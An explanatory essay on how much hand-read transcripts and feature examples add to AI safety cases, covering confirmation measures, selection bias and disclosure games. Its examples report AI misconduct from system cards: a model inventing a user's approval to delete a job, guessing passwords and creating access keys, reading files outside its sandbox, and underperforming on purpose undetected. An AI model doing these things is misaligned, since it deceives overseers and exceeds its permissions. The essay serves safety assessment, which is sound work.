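# How much confidence eyeballed examples should add to an assurance argument

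## What are eyeballed examples, and what is an assurance argument?

An assurance argument is a structured argument from evidence about a system to a conclusion about it, such as "this aircraft is safe to fly" or "this AI model is safe enough to release". Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways have written such arguments for decades, and AI developers have begun to do the same. Some of the evidence about an AI model comes from a researcher reading its answers, following the record of what it did on a computer, or studying a display of what went on inside it. An eyeballed example is any output, record or display that a person judged by looking at it, without a scoring rule fixed beforehand. Safety engineering has methods for weighing evidence and doubts, and statistics has methods for judging samples and the people who read them, so both of these older disciplines bear on how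 much confidence eyeballed examples deserve.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is a typical place to find eyeballed examples. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its capabilities, tests and risks. OpenAI describes its card for GPT-5.6 as a report of its work "to understand and mitigate" the safety risks before deployment. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one large language model with two levels of safeguards. Before releasing it, Anthropic looked for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer and the users intend. Experts read hundreds of transcripts by hand, and automated tools went through far more. A transcript is the record of one model run, with its prompts, reasoning, actions and outputs. The company found several things it called worrying, judged that none of them implied more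 risk than its previous most capable model had posed, and kept its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". That estimate rests partly on people having read transcripts and seen nothing worse. How much it rests on this depends on the argument that connects the transcripts to the estimate.

### From evidence to conclusion

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes an assurance case as a tree. The top-level claim is the conclusion that the whole argument is meant to justify. Below it are subclaims, and an argument step links each claim to the subclaims beneath it by giving the reason they are enough to justify it. The branches end in evidence. A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings that can be true or false. Evidence is an observation or an experiment, and somebody has to argue that it supports the claim. When the top-level claim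 is about safety, engineers call the argument and its evidence a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition from the safety literature that restricts the claim to "a given application in a given operating environment", so a good case for one use of a system does not apply to another.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, works through a small case for an insulin pump, in which a single branch needs only four nodes. The top-level claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The argument step is that the pump is adequately safe if the risk from every hazard in the hazard log is as low as reasonably practicable. The log has three hazards (blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection), and each gets a subclaim, for instance that the risk of dangerously low blood sugar is as low as reasonably practicable.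 The evidence, such as the results of dosing tests, goes under that subclaim.

All three subclaims can be true of a dangerous pump if the log omits a fourth hazard, so they don't guarantee that the pump is "adequately safe". Bloomfield and Rushby want the author to add a claim that the list is complete, supported by its own evidence. This turns an inductive step, which only makes the conclusion likely, into a deductive one, which guarantees it. They accept that some steps will stay inductive, and want authors to mark the gap in those steps.

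An AI developer's argument can have the same shape. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the case about misalignment into eight main claims. Claim 3 is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that pervades its behaviour without the company knowing. One of its four subclaims, Claim 3.4, is that such misalignment is unlikely "given our alignment assessment". The hundreds of hand-read transcripts for the new model belong under Claim 3.4, next to the automated tests. When Anthropic applied the argument to Mythos 5.1, it conceded that the evidence for this subclaim had become somewhat weaker, because staff had used the new model less than its predecessor. It left its confidence in Claim 3 roughly unchanged because several other subclaims also support it. The transcripts therefore support the conclusion that risk is "low" only through a few intermediate claims, and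 they are only part of the evidence for it.

Authors sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues point to a published framework for AI safety cases in which evidence is attached directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument for why the evidence establishes the claim. Eyeballed examples make this omission easy because a vivid transcript next to a claim feels like proof. People who set out to show that a system is safe also tend to notice evidence that agrees with them. Hawkins recalls the inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The inquiry's author, Charles Haddon-Cave, called the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" and complained that its writers had assumed safety when they should have been managing risk.

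### What people look at

The simplest eyeballed example is a single model output, such as an answer, a plan or a piece of code. Many of these come from red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail or do harm so that the developer learns of the weakness before an adversary does. Anthropic had specialists in biology and chemistry try to develop catastrophic weapons scenarios with the model's help. They rated the help on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The scale existed before anyone looked at the outputs, so those ratings are not eyeballed examples. The reviewers' other observations are closer to eyeballed examples. They noted that the model dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and that some of its dose figures proved to be guesses. Using a scale still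 involves personal judgement (two of the chemists put the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0), but it lets others count and compare the judgements.

Transcripts of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, take more work to judge. In one run that Anthropic describes, Fable 5.1 needed the user's explicit approval to delete a job and free computing capacity. It supplied a quotation in which the user gave that approval, but the user had never written it. The quotation looks normal, so a reader can see the problem only by comparing it with everything the user had typed.

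Displays of a model's internals are further still from ordinary reading. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations. A feature is a direction or unit in these numbers that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as legal language or an insult. Single units often respond to a jumble of unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands or millions. In symbols, it approximates an activation x by

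x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is the direction of one feature, each f is the strength of that feature on the text at hand, and b is a constant. On any given piece of text nearly all the f's are zero, hence "sparse". The procedure yields features without names. To find out what one of them stands for, a researcher commonly pulls up the passages on which it is strongest, reads perhaps twenty, and writes a label. The label rests on eyeballed examples.

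Readings of a model's internals can also be scored on a fixed scale. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic examined the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked a state, such as awareness of being in a test, to a concrete choice the model made. For awareness of being in a test, 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or more. This figure is a measurement because the scoring followed a stated rule, even if the rule is debatable.

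### Illustrating, suggesting and supporting

Authors put eyeballed examples to different uses, and the card for Mythos 5.1 has a clear instance of each.

One use of eyeballed examples is to illustrate a result that other evidence has established. To measure how often the model, during training, reasoned about a grader that the prompt had not mentioned, Anthropic had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcripts and give a yes-or-no verdict on each. Anthropic then printed part of one transcript, picked at random from those with a "yes". The excerpt shows readers what the behaviour looks like, but the rates come from the verdicts and would be the same without it.

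An example can also suggest a hypothesis. Early in the same training run, staff reviewing material by hand noticed that some practice tasks rewarded destructive actions. A few tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a password, so it learned to guess common ones and, in extreme cases, to create new access keys for itself. Anthropic suspected a wider habit and built a test from environments without this flaw. The model tried to guess credentials in every run and went on to more serious tampering in about 20% of them. In a later audit of all the computer-use environments, about half turned out to reward hacking or make it possible. Nobody would have built the test without the manual review, but the confidence that the habit was general came from the test.

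When examples are used as support, by contrast, the claim depends on what people saw in them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 cannot dramatically accelerate AI research by automating it. Its most significant ground was that staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and that it did "not seem close" to replacing them. Benchmark trends and internal measures of research speed were secondary. The main ground is therefore an impression that many people formed from many examples, few of which were published. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the following card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls such risk judgements "a function of vibes". He says they lead to good decisions most of the time, though he rejects this one for the newer model.

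Examples add confidence to the argument only when they support a claim, not when they merely illustrate it. A transcript that illustrates a measured rate is already counted in that rate, so letting it raise confidence again would count it twice. Examples that prompted a hypothesis cannot also test it, because the hypothesis was built to fit them. A quick way to check whether an example is support is to remove it and see whether the evidence for the claim is weaker.

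The same example can serve a different use when the claim changes, though. If someone read the printed transcript and found that the model had not been reasoning about a grader, the transcript would become evidence about whether Opus 4.8 is a reliable rater. The first sightings of password guessing only suggested a general habit, but they were enough to prove that at least some tasks rewarded it.

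### What one example can settle

That last point depends on whether the claim is an existence claim or a general claim. An existence claim is that something happens at least once, such as "the model can do this." A general claim covers all cases, such as "the model never does this" or "this feature always means that." One genuine example proves an existence claim and refutes the general claim that the thing never happens, but no handful of examples proves a general claim, however well they agree.

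An incident during outside testing of Fable 5.1 shows that one example can establish that a model is capable of something, while a sample of examples can fail to reveal it. A partner of Anthropic ran the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and allowed it to send code to a compiler outside. In one of thousands of trials, the model wrote code that fetched files from outside the sandbox when the compiler processed it. That one trial was enough to establish that the model can do this, and the partner then found that the earlier Fable 5 had done the same. If someone had instead read a few hundred of those trials at random, they would most likely have missed that one and seen nothing to contradict the false claim that the model stays inside its sandbox.

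Even an existence claim needs careful wording. The record must be authentic, the files must really have been out of bounds, and the claim must not go beyond what the example shows. This example shows that the model can read files outside its sandbox. Whether the model would set out to escape is a separate claim, and Anthropic argued against reading the incident that way, noting that the model did not hide what it did and did not appear to be looking for weaknesses.

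Suppose the twenty passages that activate a feature most strongly all come from legal contracts. They prove that some contracts activate it strongly. But "this feature means legal contracts" combines two general claims, that the feature is active only on contracts and that contracts reliably activate it. The twenty passages can't establish either claim, because they leave out texts that activate the feature weakly and contracts that don't activate it at all.

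Most safety claims are general, so one bad example can weaken them more than one good example can support them. Developers' wording often reflects this. OpenAI wrote that it had "not seen evidence of" GPT-6 Astra concealing messages in its written reasoning. This describes the result of OpenAI's search, and it could be true even if the model does conceal messages. OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because in adversarial tests the same model managed to underperform on purpose without being detected. Feakins and colleagues object that too many safety cases for frontier AI present a system as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, with test flights as one step among many. The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, who train their models and cannot specify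 each part as an aircraft designer can. But this also makes them more dependent on searching for problems, and so on how good the search was.

Many claims in safety cases fall between "can" and "never". Anthropic's report that Fable 5.1 worked around safety classifiers in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions is a claim about a rate, which no single transcript can establish. Claim 3 in its risk report, that unknown severe misalignment is "very unlikely", is about a probability. Transcripts that show nothing concerning can add some support to a claim like that. How much they add depends on how much more probable such transcripts are if the claim is true than if it is false.

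## How do assurance methods weigh a single piece of evidence?

In Assurance 2.0, assessors compare how probable each piece of evidence is if a claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. They first have to settle exactly what the evidence records and which claim they are weighing it against.

### What the evidence is and what it means

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) brings evidence into an argument in two steps. The first goes from the evidence to a measured claim, which states only what the evidence is. The second goes from there to a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the argument. In the paper's standard example, engineers test a program against its requirements. The measured claim is that the tests exercised the code to a specified level of coverage, and the useful claim is that the program has no unreachable code.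 (Such code is a hazard because a fault may make it run.) The second step needs a theory of testing that explains why this coverage rules out unreachable code, along with side-claims, which are the conditions for the theory to apply. One such condition, given in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), is that engineers must measure coverage on the compiled program, not its source code.

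Suppose a developer's staff inspect a model for deception. They might use the measured claim "we read 50 transcripts and flagged none" to support the useful claim "the model does not deceive users." The measured claim is close to certain once somebody has checked the records, and Bloomfield and Rushby normally give it a probability of 1. Nearly all the doubt is in the step from the measured claim to the useful one. Even "the 50 transcripts contain no deception" goes beyond the measured claim, since the staff may have missed some.

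To reach the useful claim, the developer needs a theory of how often a deceptive model deceives, what deception looks like in a transcript, and how well readers spot it. The developer also needs side-claims, such as that the transcripts are complete and came from the version it is about to release. Nobody could have caught Fable 5.1's invented quotation in a transcript that left out the user's messages. Software engineers can cite established theories of test coverage for their second step, but transcript readers have no theory as settled.

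Bloomfield and Rushby also count a whole test campaign, rather than each individual test, as evidence. By the same rule, the evidence from reading transcripts is the whole exercise, including how many transcripts the staff read, how they read them and what they found. A developer that publishes three reassuring transcripts has shown a small part of its evidence.

### Why a high probability is not enough

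The obvious way to express confidence in a claim C, given evidence E, is the posterior probability P(C | E), which is the assessor's degree of belief in C, on a scale from 0 to 1, after taking E into account. The prior probability P(C) is the assessor's degree of belief beforehand, so both probabilities are subjective.

A high posterior does not show that the evidence did any work. A team that was already 95% sure that its model was honest might read 50 clean transcripts and report that it is now 96% sure. That sounds like a strong result, but the team brought nearly all of the 96% with it. For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, judge evidence by confirmation measures, which express how far the evidence supports the claim over and above what people believed already. These are three of them, with ¬C standing for "C is false":

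Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

Kemeny–Oppenheim(C, E) = [ P(E | C) − P(E | ¬C) ] / [ P(E | C) + P(E | ¬C) ]

All of these measures are positive when the evidence supports the claim, zero when it is irrelevant and negative when it counts against the claim. They differ in what the assessor must judge. Keynes's measure, from 1921, compares the probability the assessor gives the claim before and after seeing the evidence. An assessor can supply both probabilities without thinking about what a deceptive model's transcripts would look like.

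Good's measure, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. If the claim is that a model doesn't deceive users and the evidence is 50 clean transcripts, the assessor has to estimate how likely those transcripts would be if the model did deceive users. Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, from 1952, uses the same two probabilities and gives a result on a scale from −1 to 1.

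The fraction inside Good's logarithm is the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule connects it to belief in the claim:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 gives odds of 3.

### Fifty clean transcripts

Suppose an assessor gives the clean result a probability of 0.95 if the model is honest, because readers sometimes raise a false alarm, and 0.80 if the model deceives users, because it may deceive rarely and the readers may miss it. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. If the assessor's prior probability that the model is honest is 0.70, the prior odds are 2.33 and the posterior odds are 2.77. The clean result from fifty transcripts therefore raises the probability that the model is honest by about 3.5 percentage points, to 0.735.

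The next table gives the result for a sceptic, for this assessor and for the confident team, using logarithms to base 10.

| Prior | Posterior | Keynes | Good | Kemeny–Oppenheim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.337 | 0.051 | 0.075 | 0.086 |
| 0.70 | 0.735 | 0.021 | 0.075 | 0.086 |
| 0.95 | 0.958 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.086 |

The team that learned least has the highest posterior. Good's measure is the same in every row, so people who disagree about the model can still agree on how strong the transcripts are as evidence. Keynes's measure shrinks as the prior rises, and the prior also limits how high it can go. For someone who starts at 0.70, even conclusive proof would score only 0.15. Bloomfield and Rushby call a Keynes score of 0.26 "rather lukewarm", but an assessor needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 to get that score by moving from neutral (0.5) to confident (0.9). An assessor who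 already trusted the model would therefore find a fixed pass mark on Keynes's measure harder to reach, whatever the quality of the evidence.

A flagged transcript would have had a much larger effect. On the same figures, the readers flag something with probability 0.05 if the model is honest and 0.20 if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.25. The assessor's belief would then fall from 0.70 to about 0.37. Clean results carry little information because the assessor expected them whether or not the model was honest.

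The 0.80 combines different cases, because "the model deceives users" is true both of a model that lies often and of one that lies once in a million conversations. Suppose the assessor thinks a deceptive model is three times as likely to lie rarely as to lie often, and that the clean result has a probability of 0.98 for the rare liar and 0.26 for the frequent one. The weighted average is still 0.80. After the assessor reads the transcripts, the probability that the model lies often drops from 7.5% to about 2%, while the probability that it lies rarely rises slightly, from 22.5% to about 24%. The transcripts therefore support the narrower claim that the model does not deceive users often, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.7, but give almost no support to the claim that it never deceives them.

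To raise confidence in the original claim from 0.70 to 0.95, the assessor would need evidence that a deceptive model had less than about a 12% chance of producing. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise developers to look for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. For inspection, this means reading transcripts from situations where a deceptive model would probably reveal its deception.

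Once assessors have accepted that the evidence discriminates well enough, Bloomfield and Rushby account for doubt about the side-claim by multiplying the posterior by the confidence in that claim. If the assessor were 90% sure that the transcripts came from the right version of the model, the result would be 0.735 × 0.90, or about 0.66. That is below the prior of 0.70, though reading the transcripts can't have made the model less honest. The result is this low because the product adds nothing for the 10% of cases in which the side-claim fails, even though the model might well be honest in those too. It is best read as a cautious figure for what this argument supports, not as the assessor's best estimate.

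### The returning aircraft

Sometimes the second step fails because the measured claim is misstated. The 2022 report by Bloomfield and Rushby gives an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked the Statistical Research Group in New York where extra armour would save the most aircraft. The air force had examined many damaged planes on their return and found 1.11 bullet holes per square foot on the engines, 1.55 on the fuel system, 1.73 on the fuselage and 1.8 on the rest of the plane.

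Abraham Wald, a statistician in the group, advised putting the armour where the planes in the sample had no holes, even though the fuselage had the most holes of the named parts and so seemed the place for it. The measured claim, "the fuselage is the part with the heaviest damage", is about damage, while the useful claim is about survival. To connect the two, the statisticians had to notice that all the planes in the sample had survived. If enemy fire hit all parts about equally, the planes with the missing engine hits were the ones that never came back. The correct measured claim is therefore that the fuselage is the part that can take the heaviest damage without the loss of the plane.

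The story has been embellished, but its statistical point doesn't depend on how the conversation with the air force went. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, finds "a solid germ of truth" in the story but very little evidence for the best parts. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) reprints a recollection by W. Allen Wallis that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes. Wald's own memoranda, which the Center for Naval Analyses published in 1980, explain how to estimate a part's vulnerability, the probability that a hit on it destroys the plane.

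Transcripts can mislead in the same way. If an automatic filter had removed suspicious conversations before the staff read any, "we read 50 transcripts and flagged none" would be true but badly incomplete. The measured claim would have to include the fact that the 50 had passed the filter. With the filter in place, a clean result would be likely even for a model that regularly deceived users, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

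### Good's ravens

Bloomfield and Rushby take their other case from a one-page paper by Good, and in this case the observation is perfectly accurate. The claim is that all ravens are black. Under Nicod's criterion, only observations of ravens bear on this claim, and a black raven tends to confirm it. Good constructed an example in which a black raven counts against it.

Suppose we live in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random from our world, and it is a black raven. The chance of this was about 1 in 10,000 in the first world and about 1 in 1,000 in the second, so the likelihood ratio for "all ravens are black" is about 0.1. If we thought the two worlds equally likely beforehand, we should now give the claim a probability of only about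 9%. The bird is consistent with the claim, but it is stronger evidence that we live in the world with more ravens, which is the one with a white raven.

Something similar can happen to someone who reads transcripts. Suppose a developer claims that its model always admits it when it has faked a result. The model might rarely fake results and always admit it, or it might fake them ten times as often and fail to admit it once in a thousand times. A reader opens a transcript at random and finds the model admitting that it faked a result. This is about ten times as probable if the model is of the second kind, for which the developer's claim is false, even though many people would take the transcript as a reassuring example of honesty.

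How the example is picked also matters. If someone had picked at random from the ravens alone, the probability of getting a black one would have been 1 in the first world and 0.999 in the second, so a black raven would have supported the claim very slightly. An assessor therefore can't tell whether an example that agrees with a claim supports the claim or counts against it without knowing what the alternatives are and how likely the example was to be picked under each.

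### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The 0.95 and 0.80 are invented, and in a real case somebody would have to supply them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to an argument that an AI system could not help with serious cyberattacks. They noted that Assurance 2.0 describes no process for getting the numbers from experts and sets no threshold for sufficient evidence. They found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but thought the attempt improved the safety case.

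Psychologists have also found that people handle such probabilities badly. In a well-known problem that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, 1% of the population has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of being ill, but the average answer people give is 85%.

Bloomfield and Rushby offer a generous interpretation. The positive test is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 10, and they suggest that people sense this strength and report it when asked for a probability. On this view, people are naturally good at weighing evidence, which is the skill they need to use confirmation measures. The interpretation may be right, but that would be a problem for Keynes's measure, because an assessor who reports the strength of the evidence when asked for a posterior will put the wrong number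 into the formula. Good's measure is safer in this respect because assessors don't have to estimate a posterior to use it.

Bloomfield and Rushby's more practical reply is that rough judgements are often enough. When they first set out the method, they gave the example of a test oracle, which engineers use to decide whether a program has passed a test. The claim is that the oracle is sound, and the evidence is that engineers validated it extensively against the previous version of the system. Most people would rate the probability of the claim as "high". Then a critic asks whether the requirements have changed since that version, and the answer is "yes, a little". The old validation would have gone just as well whether or not the oracle can handle the new requirements, so without further information it is no evidence that the oracle is sound now. People can see this without numbers, and in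 most cases Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numerical values, along with some experiments on made-up numbers to see what would follow.

This reply succeeds where the evidence is weak. To show that 50 clean transcripts are weak evidence, a critic needs only one believable account of how a deceptive model would have produced them, such as that it rarely deceives people. The transcripts are weak evidence whether the exact figure is 0.80 or 0.90.

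It works much less well when a developer wants to show that the evidence is strong. With the prior at 0.70 and the other likelihood at 0.95, an assessor who gives a deceptive model a 40% chance of producing the clean result ends up at about 0.85, while one who gives it a 10% chance ends up at about 0.96. Both might describe that chance as "low". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports only verbal ratings, partly because its reviewers, including Bloomfield, considered the likelihoods "highly subjective". A developer that wants more than an opinion about how often a deceptive model would produce a clean result has to measure it, for instance by giving its readers transcripts from a model it has deliberately trained to deceive and counting how often they flag nothing.

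## How does the way examples were chosen change what they show?

A selection rule is the procedure somebody used to choose which examples to show. The rule is part of the evidence, as with Good's ravens, and in simple cases an assessor can calculate how much difference it makes.

### Ten fitting passages

Suppose researchers label a feature "legal language" and claim that 90% of the passages that activate it contain legal language. A critic thinks the figure is 30%. The researchers publish ten passages, and all ten contain legal language. To keep the sums simple, assume that anyone can tell whether a passage fits the label and that the passages are independent.

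If the researchers drew the ten at random from everything that activates the feature, each passage had a 0.9 chance of fitting on their own view and a 0.3 chance on the critic's. The likelihood ratio is

(0.9 / 0.3)¹⁰ = 3¹⁰ = 59,049

An assessor who initially gave the researchers a 0.1% chance of being right, and the critic a 99.9% chance, would now give the researchers about 98%.

Now suppose that they drew 20 passages at random, read them all and published ten that fit. They can do this whenever at least ten of the 20 fit. If each passage fits with probability p, the binomial distribution gives the chance of this for n passages:

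P(at least 10 of n fit) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 10 to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j passages out of n. With n = 20, the chance of finding at least ten fitting passages is almost exactly 1 if p is 0.9, and 0.048 if p is 0.3. The likelihood ratio drops to 1 / 0.048, or about 21. With n = 200, even the critic expects about 60 fitting passages, so the researchers are almost certain to find ten whoever is right, and the ratio is 1.

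| How the ten reached the reader | Probability if 90% fit | Probability if 30% fit | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at random | 0.35 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 59,049 |
| Best ten of 12 | 0.89 | 0.00021 | about 4,300 |
| Best ten of 20 | almost 1 | 0.048 | about 21 |
| Best ten of 30 | almost 1 | 0.41 | about 2.4 |
| Best ten of 200 | almost 1 | almost 1 | about 1 |
| Worst ten of 20 | 0.12 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | about 3.5 billion |

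In the last row, someone hostile to the claim picks the ten least convincing of 20 passages. If those ten fit, all 20 must fit, so the ratio is 3²⁰. The same ten passages could appear in every row.

The rows for the best ten differ only in the denominator, the number of passages the researchers examined. A reader who knows the denominator can work out the ratio, but would learn far more from the number that fitted. If the researchers reported that exactly ten of the 20 fitted, the ratio would be (0.9/0.3)¹⁰ × (0.1/0.7)¹⁰, or about 0.0002, which is nearly 4,800 to 1 in the critic's favour, from the same ten passages. About 18 of the 20 should fit if the researchers' figure is right, and about six if the critic's is. The result favours the researchers only if at least 13 fit.

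Readers often don't know how the examples were chosen. Suppose a reader is 99% sure that the ten passages were drawn at random, but sees a 1% chance that they are the best of 200. The likelihood ratio is then only about 35. If the critic is right, a random draw would almost never produce ten fitting passages, so cherry-picking becomes the best explanation for them. If the reader puts the chance of cherry-picking at 10%, the ratio is about 4. These figures assume that researchers are equally likely to cherry-pick whether or not their claim is true, which favors the researchers, since people with a weak case have more reason to do it.

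Even a random draw can provide only weak evidence. The ratio of 59,049 comes from comparing 90% with the critic's 30%. If the critic had said 80%, the ratio would have been (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2. And if all ten passages came from the same contract, they would provide little more evidence than one.

### Selection rules in use

Published examples are usually chosen by one of six kinds of rule. Under any of them, a genuine example proves that at least one such case exists, but what a reader can conclude about the cases not shown depends on the rule.

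| Rule | What the examples can support | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | A rate in the population sampled | Rare cases, and other populations |
| Stratified draw (random within set groups) | A rate in each group, and an overall rate if the groups' sizes are known | Rare cases within a group |
| Highest-scoring | A description of the extreme cases | The ordinary and weak cases |
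| Flagged by a classifier | How often the classifier's flags are right | The problems it missed |
| Picked for clarity | An explanation of what the claim means | How typical such cases are |
| Picked to persuade | That a case this good exists | Nearly everything else, unless the reader knows how many there were to pick from |

Work on model internals still commonly uses the highest-scoring examples. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes a study that drew features at random but had a model explain each one from its ten highest-activating sentences, the "standard" choice. The random draw allows conclusions about the typical feature, but the top ten sentences don't allow conclusions about a feature's typical activation. If the strength of an activation had nothing to do with its meaning, the top ten would be as good as a random ten, and the ratio would be 59,049, as in the example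 above. But if the critic is right and the 30% that fit are also the strongest, the top ten will all fit anyway and the ratio is 1. A reader can't tell from the ten sentences which case applies.

In tests on a sparse autoencoder with 131,000 features, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found that labels based on examples from the whole range of activations scored significantly higher than labels based on the top activations alone. Researchers score a label by how well another model, given only the label and a piece of text, predicts whether the feature is active. Scores did not differ greatly between labels based on examples drawn at random and labels based on fixed numbers of examples from each band of activation strength.

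Some researchers choose examples by more than one rule. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model wrote each label from up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activations, ranked by strength. This mix is sensible for writing a label, since the top examples make the concept easy to see and the others show where it stops applying, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often the label fits. Suppose the label fits all five examples from the strongest quarter, four from the second, one from the third and none from the weakest. The estimate is then 50%. Adding ten top examples that all fit, without any weighting, would raise it to 67%. The researchers avoided this problem by testing the labels on separate articles, with up to 50 active examples from across the quarters and 50 random inactive ones. In a harder test, the inactive examples were passages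 that activated a similar feature.

A sample doesn't have to be uniform to support an estimate of a rate, as long as each example's chance of selection is known. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports on importance sampling, in which researchers draw more informative examples more often and then weight them to correct for this. An example with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much. With human raters, this method gave about the same error as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. The same correction can't be made for the ten best examples from an unknown number, because their chances of selection aren't known.

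Classifiers create a different gap, because readers check only the transcripts that were flagged. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 100,000 transcripts for deception, and readers who check all 100 agree with 80 of the flags. The developer has learned that the flags are right 80% of the time and that at least 80 transcripts contain deception, but not how many of the 99,900 unread transcripts do. An excerpt picked at random from the flagged transcripts, like the one Anthropic printed about an unmentioned grader, can represent only the flagged transcripts.

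Authors who pick examples for clarity usually mean well, but the unclear cases they leave out are often the ones that would have helped a reader decide between a claim and its rival. Omitting those cases weakens the likelihood ratio just as much when the author wants to help the reader as when the author wants to win the argument. Intentions still matter, because an author who wants to persuade will adapt to what the audience expects, and the audience can adapt in turn.

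### When the sender wants to persuade

Economists study this with disclosure models, in which a sender has true information, wants the receiver to act in a certain way, and chooses how much to reveal. They look for an equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its strategy.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) imagines a salesman with N pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal any of them but can't lie, and he earns more when the buyer buys more. The buyer can tell when he is holding something back. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, and the salesman discloses everything. A salesman whose product scores 9 out of 10 would lose sales by keeping quiet, because the buyer would assume the product was worse. Once salesmen with nines disclose their scores, those with eights have the same reason to disclose theirs, and so on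 down the scale.

If a developer announces 50 tests and publishes 40, readers should assume that the other ten went badly. That inference fails if nobody outside the developer knows that there were 50. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves open what happens when the buyer can't verify how many observations the seller has.

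Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only k of the N pieces of information. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the k most favourable pieces and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. This is much closer to the position of someone reading a system card with three transcripts, except that Milgrom's buyer still knows N.

*Communicating with Anecdotes* (Haghtalab, Immorlica and colleagues, 2022) models a sender who also cares about the truth. The state of the world is a number θ, and the sender holds n anecdotes, each equal to θ plus random noise. She must pass on exactly one, unaltered. The receiver wants to take the action θ + M_R, the sender wants him to take θ + M_S, and each loses the square of the distance between the action he takes and their own ideal. The receiver knows n, the distribution of the noise, and the gap between M_R and M_S.

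The sender is tempted to pick an anecdote that leans her way. The receiver expects this and subtracts the average bias, δ, from whatever he hears. Since he will subtract it, she aims further out, at a target that lies a distance r from her best estimate of the truth. Anecdotes get scarcer away from the truth, so the nearest one to her target tends to fall short of it, and in equilibrium the average shortfall equals the gap in preferences:

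r − δ = M_S − M_R

A sender with a great many anecdotes nearly always has one close to her target, so she falls short only when the target is far out in the tail. Even a small disagreement with the receiver therefore leads her to send something close to her most extreme anecdote, although she very probably also has one from which the receiver could learn θ almost exactly.

The receiver's correction works, so the sender doesn't mislead him on average. But he loses precision, because extreme values can be a poor guide to the centre. How much he loses depends on the noise. If it follows a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal, the most extreme of a huge number of anecdotes leaves him with an error variance of about 1.64 (at a noise scale of 1). A like-minded sender who knows the truth and picks whichever of two anecdotes is closer to it leaves him with 0.5. He therefore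 does better listening to a like-minded sender with two anecdotes than to an expert with a million whose preferences differ enough from his. With normal noise, however, an expert with enough anecdotes is the better source, no matter how much their preferences differ.

That last result suggests that selection isn't always harmful. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the n highest of k observations with n random ones, for an evaluator who knows k and must decide, for instance, whether to approve a drug. When the noise is normal, the selected sample is always more informative. For example, if each score has normal noise with variance 1, the best of ten scores is on average about 1.54 too high, but its variance is only 0.34. An evaluator who subtracts 1.54 therefore gets a better estimate than from one random score. A 2018 version of the paper gives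 the exact condition for one reported observation. If F is the cumulative distribution of the noise, more selection helps when −log F is log-concave, as with normal or logistic noise, and harms when it is log-convex, as with exponential noise. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary case, where selection only adds a constant, log k, to the observation.

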